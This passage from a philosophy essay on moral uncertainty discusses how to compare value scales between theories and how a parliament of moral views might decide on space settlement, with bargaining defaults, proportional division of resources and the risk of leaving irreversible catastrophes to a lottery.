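When both theories have unlimited stakes, the answer depends on how one compares their units. Suppose 1 per cent of settlers will suffer, and someone is unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism or a view that gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness. If a happy life is worth 1 on both theories, the average settler's life is worth 0.98 on the first and about −9 on the second. This person should oppose settlement if their credence in the second theory is above about 10 per cent. Suppose instead that a life of suffering is worth −1 on both theories, so that a happy life is worth only a thousandth on the second. The average life is then worth about −0.009 on the second theory, and the person should oppose settlement only if their credence in it is above about 99 per cent. The second theory gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness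 in both cases, and neither theory determines which scale is right.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliament of moral views that the Center on Long-Term Risk later recommended. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and one does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a metaphor and admitted that it left some details open. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) add a voting rule. Delegates negotiate, and may trade votes or propose compromises. They then vote, and a lottery gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, so a theory with 51 per cent of the seats can't always get its way.

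Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a suffering-focused view, with the same values as in the bargain over space. If the delegates make no deal, the lottery is worth 60 to one group and −60 to the other. Both groups prefer safeguards, so they have good reason to vote together for them. This doesn't require comparing the two theories' units, and a theory with a tiny credence can't dominate the decision just because its stakes are enormous.

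The lottery also provides a default, but others are possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that theories don't literally bargain, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They consider several defaults, including a lottery like this one, the worst available result for each theory, and doing nothing. In the example, the first two lead to safeguards. If doing nothing means that nobody settles space, the suffering-focused delegates have no reason to accept anything except a ban. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the expected-value method.

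Newberry and Ord note that every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect, and they mostly rely on common sense to decide which motions the delegates consider. A group of people would also need a basis other than one person's credences for allocating seats. The obvious choice would be to allocate them in proportion to each view's number of supporters, but that would count only people who are alive and able to choose a moral view.

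People can sometimes divide resources instead of voting. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses a donor who splits her money among charities in proportion to her credence in the theories that recommend them. People could divide galaxies in the same way, but not a decision about whether humanity should survive.

A lottery is especially unattractive for catastrophic, irreversible decisions. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in strict negative utilitarianism and thinks extinction would reduce suffering. If the delegates made no deal, the lottery would have a 1 per cent chance of choosing extinction. The other delegates would concede a great deal to avoid this, which would give a lot of influence to a theory the person hardly believes. The person could refuse to put extinction to a vote, but would then need a criterion for deciding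 which irreversible acts are too catastrophic to leave to chance.
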